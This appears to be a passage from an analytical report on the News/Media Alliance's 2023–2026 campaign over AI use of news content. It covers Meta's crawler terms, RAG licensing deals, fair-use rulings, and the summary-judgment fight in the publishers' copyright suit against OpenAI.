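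Jarvis had objected to such removals in 2024. He said he was disturbed that the *Times* wanted its articles erased from Common Crawl, and that scholars had used the archive for 10,000 research papers. The Alliance's demand would be easier to defend if it allowed research that isn't used for commercial AI products.

On October 7, 2026 the News/Media Alliance (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to investigate Google's spam policies. Its larger dispute with Google is still over the link between search and AI. In a submission to the UK competition regulator, Google opposed plans to let publishers choose whether their content appears in its AI search summaries, and called the publishers "free riders". According to the News/Media Alliance, Coffey replied that if all the value came from Google, it would let publishers opt out. She has a point, although Google might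 also refuse because summaries with many gaps would be less useful. Google has since softened its tone. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reported that Google said in June it was exploring new kinds of AI partnerships with publishers.

The Alliance's sharpest dispute that autumn was with Meta, whose new terms for business accounts were due to take effect on October 30. The terms would let Meta's crawlers copy any website "associated with" a business's products, and a business that objected would have to stop using Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp commercially. The News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". If a publisher accepted them, Meta could argue that it had a licence and didn't need to rely on fair use.

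Meta replied that the terms were "not about scraping news sites". On October 16 it deleted the word "train" from the list of permitted uses and said the content would support its "advertising and business products". It also said publishers could still block its crawlers with robots.txt.

In the News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (October 22, 2026), Coffey answered that the terms did not promise to respect robots.txt. She added that publishers generally had to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their ads to work, and that nothing limited what Meta could do with the text it collected. She proposed that Meta write its public assurances into the terms. The request was reasonable, since Meta would give up little by agreeing if its assurances were accurate.

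Other parts of the letter are less careful. Coffey cited an estimate that Meta owes US publishers $1.9 billion a year, but it excludes AI and so can't measure what the new terms would cost. She also wrote that any use of members' content for AI without written permission is "contrary to applicable law", although two federal judges had by then ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them.

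Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, was advising publishers on how to respond to the terms. Springer said they might have a more innocent explanation, "tone-deaf overreach" by Meta's advertising business (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline*). But Springer found the timing suspicious because bot traffic had jumped after Meta released its Muse AI.

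The campaign also extended to Australia. The News/Media Alliance's *Dozens of International Media Organizations Back Australian Creatives* (2026), published on October 20, announced international support for Australians warning against changes to their country's copyright law.

### What the Alliance's licences offer

By May 2025 the Alliance was offering its members a collective licence. It has since arranged terms with two companies, ProRata and Bria, neither of which is among the large developers it criticises. ProRata is a startup that runs Gist.AI, which answers questions from licensed articles. Bria built its business on image generation and is developing a text product for corporate customers. When it announced the Bria deal, the Alliance said such licences are particularly valuable for smaller publishers, who lack the resources to negotiate alone.

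Both companies use RAG and offer publishers half of the revenue. Software estimates how much each publisher's articles contributed to the answers and divides the money accordingly. The News/Media Alliance describes the licences as collective because it offers them to every member, but each publisher signs its own contract with the AI company. Members can't alter the agreement and generally can't show it to outsiders, but they may make their own deals elsewhere.

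Publishers receive half of the revenue, but that may not be much money if the product earns little. Suppose it brings in $1 million in a year, and a small newspaper supplies 0.1% of the material behind its answers. The publishers' half is $500,000, and the newspaper gets $500. The public summaries mention no minimum payment, and the confidentiality rule makes it hard for a publisher to compare offers. News Corp, by contrast, was big enough to negotiate with OpenAI directly.

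Coffey told Digiday that the Alliance acts as "the bridge," working out the legal terms before members contract individually with Bria. This saves both sides lawyers' fees but doesn't give small publishers the bargaining power of a group, because an AI company can sign with some members and ignore the rest.

### Whether licensing can work at scale

A true collective would negotiate for everyone and distribute the fees. At the 2024 hearing, Lynch pointed to ASCAP and BMI, which license music on behalf of songwriters and publishers. The Reuters Institute describes a similar effort for the web, the RSL Collective, which grew out of a standard that lets websites state their terms in a form bots can read. Without a collective, a few developers would have to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals.

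Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that for training, "content licensing at internet scale is impossible". He makes this argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), submitted on October 29 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. He supports neither side in the case, though he defends training as highly transformative.

This objection is strong because there are so many owners. Common Crawl's news archive alone draws on roughly fifty times as many domains as the Alliance has members. A music licence is useful to a radio station because a few organisations control most of the songs it might play. No group of newspapers controls a comparable share of the web, and many bloggers and forum users belong to no association.

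But a developer could build a model without licensing the whole internet, by combining public-domain and openly licensed text with collections bought from large owners. Existing models trained only on open text suggest this is possible, though it might mean a weaker product or a higher cost. Sag's objection is therefore strong against a rule requiring developers to license everything they now copy, but weaker against the claim that they could license much more than they do.

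It is weaker still for RAG, because a system that answers a question about a city council needs only a few good local sources and can record which ones it used. Both of the Alliance's deals are for RAG, so they are better evidence that publishers can license articles for answers than that they can license them for training.

Pachal argues that a market for current information is forming but that buyers set the price. Much of the money goes to data brokers such as Exa and Tavily, which scrape the web and resell what they collect. One estimate puts this business at about $1 billion, and very little of that money reaches newsrooms. Uncertainty over the lawsuits has also slowed the market for training data, since few companies want to pay for material that a court may soon let them use for free.

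Pachal also cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's explanation that most content isn't unique enough. An AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe, even if many publishers have one. A local paper that is the only one covering a town's politics should be in a better position, but its exclusives don't last long because copyright doesn't stop other outlets from reporting the same facts in their own words.

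Publishers could raise the price by refusing to sell until buyers offered more. But buyers can easily replace a single newspaper that refuses, and without the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, an agreement among many newspapers to refuse could break antitrust law. The Alliance's separate contracts reduce that risk, but each member must decide alone whether to accept a price.

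## The lawsuits and the Alliance's briefs, 2023 to December 2026

A publisher that dislikes the price on offer can sue, and many have. Publishers bring these cases themselves, while the Alliance coordinates members, comments on rulings and files amicus briefs, which give the court arguments or information from someone outside the case.

*The New York Times*, an Alliance member, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar suits by publishers and authors and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The news plaintiffs now seeking a decision are the *Times*, the *Daily News* and its sister papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis.

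Smaller publishers have since sued too. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* and the *New York Amsterdam News* among its plaintiffs. In the Seattle Times' *Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the plaintiffs object to RAG as well as training.

The Alliance was more closely involved in a suit against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. More than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and *The Atlantic*, filed the case in New York in February 2025, and the Alliance helped coordinate it. They accused Cohere of training on their articles, displaying or closely summarising them in answers, and putting publishers' names on fake articles its software had generated. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claims about summaries and false attribution. She found that the publishers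 had described a plausible violation, but did not decide whether they had proved it.

### Three rulings on training

The first ruling came in a dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence, a startup that wanted to build a search engine to answer legal questions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 question-and-answer memos, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes as the questions, and ROSS trained its program on the memos.

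In February 2025, Judge Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 headnotes in his *Memorandum Opinion* and rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", writing that ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to become a direct competitor.

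The decision gives publishers some help, because ROSS lost even though its product showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. But a general chatbot competes less directly with any one newspaper than ROSS did with Westlaw. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative. The decision doesn't bind Stein, whose rulings are appealed to a different court, the Second Circuit.

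Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the judges handled merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The rule also matters to publishers because many short news items leave a writer little choice of words.

The next two rulings came from California in June 2025, and both favoured developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed this distinction as nuanced. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The writers who sued had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books,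 so Alsup did not have to decide how such copying would affect the case.

Two days after that decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks these cases. But Chhabria suggested that authors with better evidence of market dilution would often win. Under that theory, AI output can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if none of it copies the work. Alsup had rejected a similar argument.

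Bartz helps publishers only where a developer got their articles unlawfully, and Kadrey helps them only if they can produce the evidence that the plaintiffs in that case lacked.

### The Alliance's three briefs

The News/Media Alliance (2025) filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters in the ROSS appeal on November 26, 2025. Smith signed it with outside lawyers. *Ross* was then the copyright owners' only clear victory on AI training and fair use, and a reversal would have left publishers with only the California decisions.

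The Alliance filed its second brief in the Mosaic litigation, in which authors are suing the developer MosaicML and its owner, Databricks, for training AI models on their books. On August 27, 2026, the Alliance joined two associations of book and journal publishers in opposing the defendants' motion for summary judgment. They applied the white paper's arguments to books, contending that the defendants had copied expression without a compelling reason and made products that could replace the originals. They also pointed to a growing licensing market. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) filed a brief supporting the defendants. The court scheduled a hearing for October 30.

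The fair use argument was difficult to make in that court because Alsup and Chhabria, who sit in the same federal district, had both already found training transformative. The argument about licensing is more useful because the licensing market has grown since the white paper.

The third brief, filed in the OpenAI litigation on October 30, 2026, covers RAG as well as training. ProPublica, the National Newspaper Association and the National Press Photographers Association co-signed it with the Alliance, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI*. ProPublica is a nonprofit that lets other outlets republish most of its stories for free, so it has less to lose in subscriptions than the *Times*, though it still has an interest in credit and in readers reaching its site.

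The Alliance has therefore shifted its emphasis in court from training towards RAG, though this partly reflects differences between the cases. ROSS's product wasn't a chatbot, and the Mosaic authors sued over training. In 2024, the Alliance had already asked the Copyright Office to treat RAG separately. It has good reason to argue this now, since neither California judge ruled on a product that fetches today's articles to answer questions.

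### 10.8 million works and 24 matches

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Their motion covers only training, while OpenAI's also covers Browse, the ChatGPT feature that reads web pages.

The damages depend on how Stein counts those works. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, normally start at $750 per infringed work. The publishers want him to count each article separately, which would make the minimum about $8.1 billion if they won on all 10.8 million. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes that method, as well as the ownership and registration of millions of the articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article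 copyright case* mentions some slight works, including a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of sports results from July 13, 1941. OpenAI picked these examples, so they don't describe the collection as a whole.

The two sides' experts also tested how often OpenAI's models reproduce the publishers' text. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives these results:

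| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim matches |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works, producing over 68,000 answers | No matches |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying from 19 works with over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis tried to force copying with over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of those publishers' works; under 4.4% of each affected work on average |

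The first test is good evidence that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest matches were 29 and 43 words. But the 20 million conversations presumably include many unrelated to news, and a search for verbatim text misses close paraphrase. Even a tiny rate also adds up for a product this popular, since 24 matches in 20 million conversations equals 1,200 in a billion.

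The last test concerns what the models have memorized. Its 2.6% figure covers only the works of those three publishers, not all 10.8 million. It means the experts extracted some text from up to 26,000 of every million works tested. They usually didn't extract much, since 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words. By comparison, the white paper's researchers got 231 consecutive words out of GPT-4 in 2023. The experts needed non-public models and settings unavailable in ordinary ChatGPT, so the test is limited evidence of what readers could extract.

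The publishers' main argument about training doesn't depend on either figure. In an October 23 filing, they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles and used them for their original purpose, delivering news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Under that argument, the copying would be unlawful even if no user ever saw a copied sentence. If Stein judges the purpose of training by what users normally receive, as Sag urges, the 24 matches would be some of OpenAI's best evidence.

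The publishers also say that the defendants' own experts admitted the models did not need news articles to learn to generalise. This fits the experiments in which small models trained without news sites did about as well, and the publishers can use it to argue that the copying lacked the justification the Supreme Court looked for in *Warhol*. But it is in tension with the Alliance's claim that its members' work is especially valuable to developers.

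### Browse and the question of permission

Browse is a form of RAG in which ChatGPT chooses pages to fetch from Microsoft's Bing search results. OpenAI describes this as collecting facts, and points out that Stein has already rejected a claim based on summaries that shared only facts with the articles. McMahon's decision in the Cohere case is compatible with Stein's, because the publishers there alleged that the summaries also took their wording. A dispute over RAG may therefore depend on comparing particular answers with particular articles.

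OpenAI's second defence of Browse is that the publishers implicitly allowed it. It cites, among other cases, *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a writer knew how to keep Google from showing stored copies of his pages and chose not to. The court treated his silence as permission. The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they did object, through their terms of use, bot blocking and lawsuits.

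The publishers have a stronger argument than OpenAI where they had blocked its crawler or already sued, but the argument is harder to make for a site that did neither. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would give legal force to the opt-out system that the Alliance has opposed since April 2023.

OpenAI complains that the publishers confuse training with Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. This is a fair objection to evidence about current news in a motion limited to training. It also gives publishers a reason to care more about Browse.

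### What counts as harm

The most obvious kind of harm is lost readers, and OpenAI has the stronger evidence on this so far. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, used individual users' data to test whether people visited the plaintiffs' sites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. He lacked the data to do this for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but offered no measurement of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. It also notes that the *Times* passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025.

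The *Times* might have grown faster without ChatGPT, and its success is weak evidence of how local papers have fared. The publishers respond that OpenAI has to prove it caused no harm, because fair use is a defence. That argument may prevent a quick defeat, but it can't replace evidence that readers left.

Lost licence fees are a different kind of harm, and the rulings conflict on whether they count. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Bibas counted the loss of "a potential market for AI training data" against ROSS (quoted in Sag, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees. If they were right, the Alliance's work on licensing would still earn its members money but would do little to help their lawsuits.

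Stein, however, has to follow the Second Circuit, which counted lost licensing fees in *Texaco*. This is one reason the *Times* wants him to rely on binding higher-court decisions rather than recent trial-court rulings, an argument described in Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Copyright Alliance (2026), a separate group representing copyright owners, argues in its brief that a robust market for AI training licences already exists.

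Sag replies that owners can't control the market for a transformative use, so a court must first decide whether the use is transformative. He also argues that some deals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer may be paying for access to text or to avoid a lawsuit. Both replies are reasonable. A contract for a live feed of stories, for example, isn't good evidence of what a developer would pay for the right to train on pages it can already read. The publishers need evidence of deals in which developers pay specifically for training.

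Market dilution is harder to apply to news than to novels. A flood of AI-generated thrillers could take sales from a novelist whose books helped train the model. But a model trained last year can't produce a report on last night's council meeting unless someone gives it a source. Dilution seems more plausible for recipes, product reviews and explanatory articles, which stay useful for years.

Sag considers the theory speculative and says that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. The harm would come from AI writing as a whole, most of which would exist even if the developer had left one publisher's articles out of the training data. This is a more serious problem for a single plaintiff than for publishers as a group, but a copyright suit concerns the use of particular works. Sag does allow that some indirect substitution for an author's expression might count.

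### The government, and a position in between

The Trump administration sided with OpenAI on training. In a statement of interest dated September 1, 2026, the United States (2026) told the court that it wants a robust and competitive AI industry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation* reports that the government advised Stein to treat training on copyrighted text as a highly transformative fair use. It describes the filing as apparently the first direct federal intervention in these cases.

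The five groups of news plaintiffs answered that the statement deserves no weight because it ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office's report, as PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) recounts. Stein is free to disagree with the Justice Department. ROSS had also brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and lost later that month. ROSS's product was a different sort of system, so its loss doesn't mean the judges rejected the government's view of generative AI. The statement also isn't a general endorsement of ChatGPT, because it addresses training apart from what a system later produces.

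Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. Both sides had already advertised their supporters. In *Majority of 'In Re*, an article for the Copyright Alliance, Harfield (2026) reported that most of the 52 briefs filed by then backed the copyright owners. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that it said backed fair use, including Sag's, although he filed in support of neither party. The number of briefs is better evidence of how well each side organised than of who is right.

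The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supported neither party. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. OpenAI left Wikimedia out of its selection. Wikimedia's view carries some weight because the foundation gives its articles away and isn't asking developers to buy licences. But it objects to reproducing pages, and OpenAI says Browse restates facts in its own words, so a judge who agreed with Wikimedia would still have to decide how much wording the answers copy. Stein had not ruled by early December 2026.
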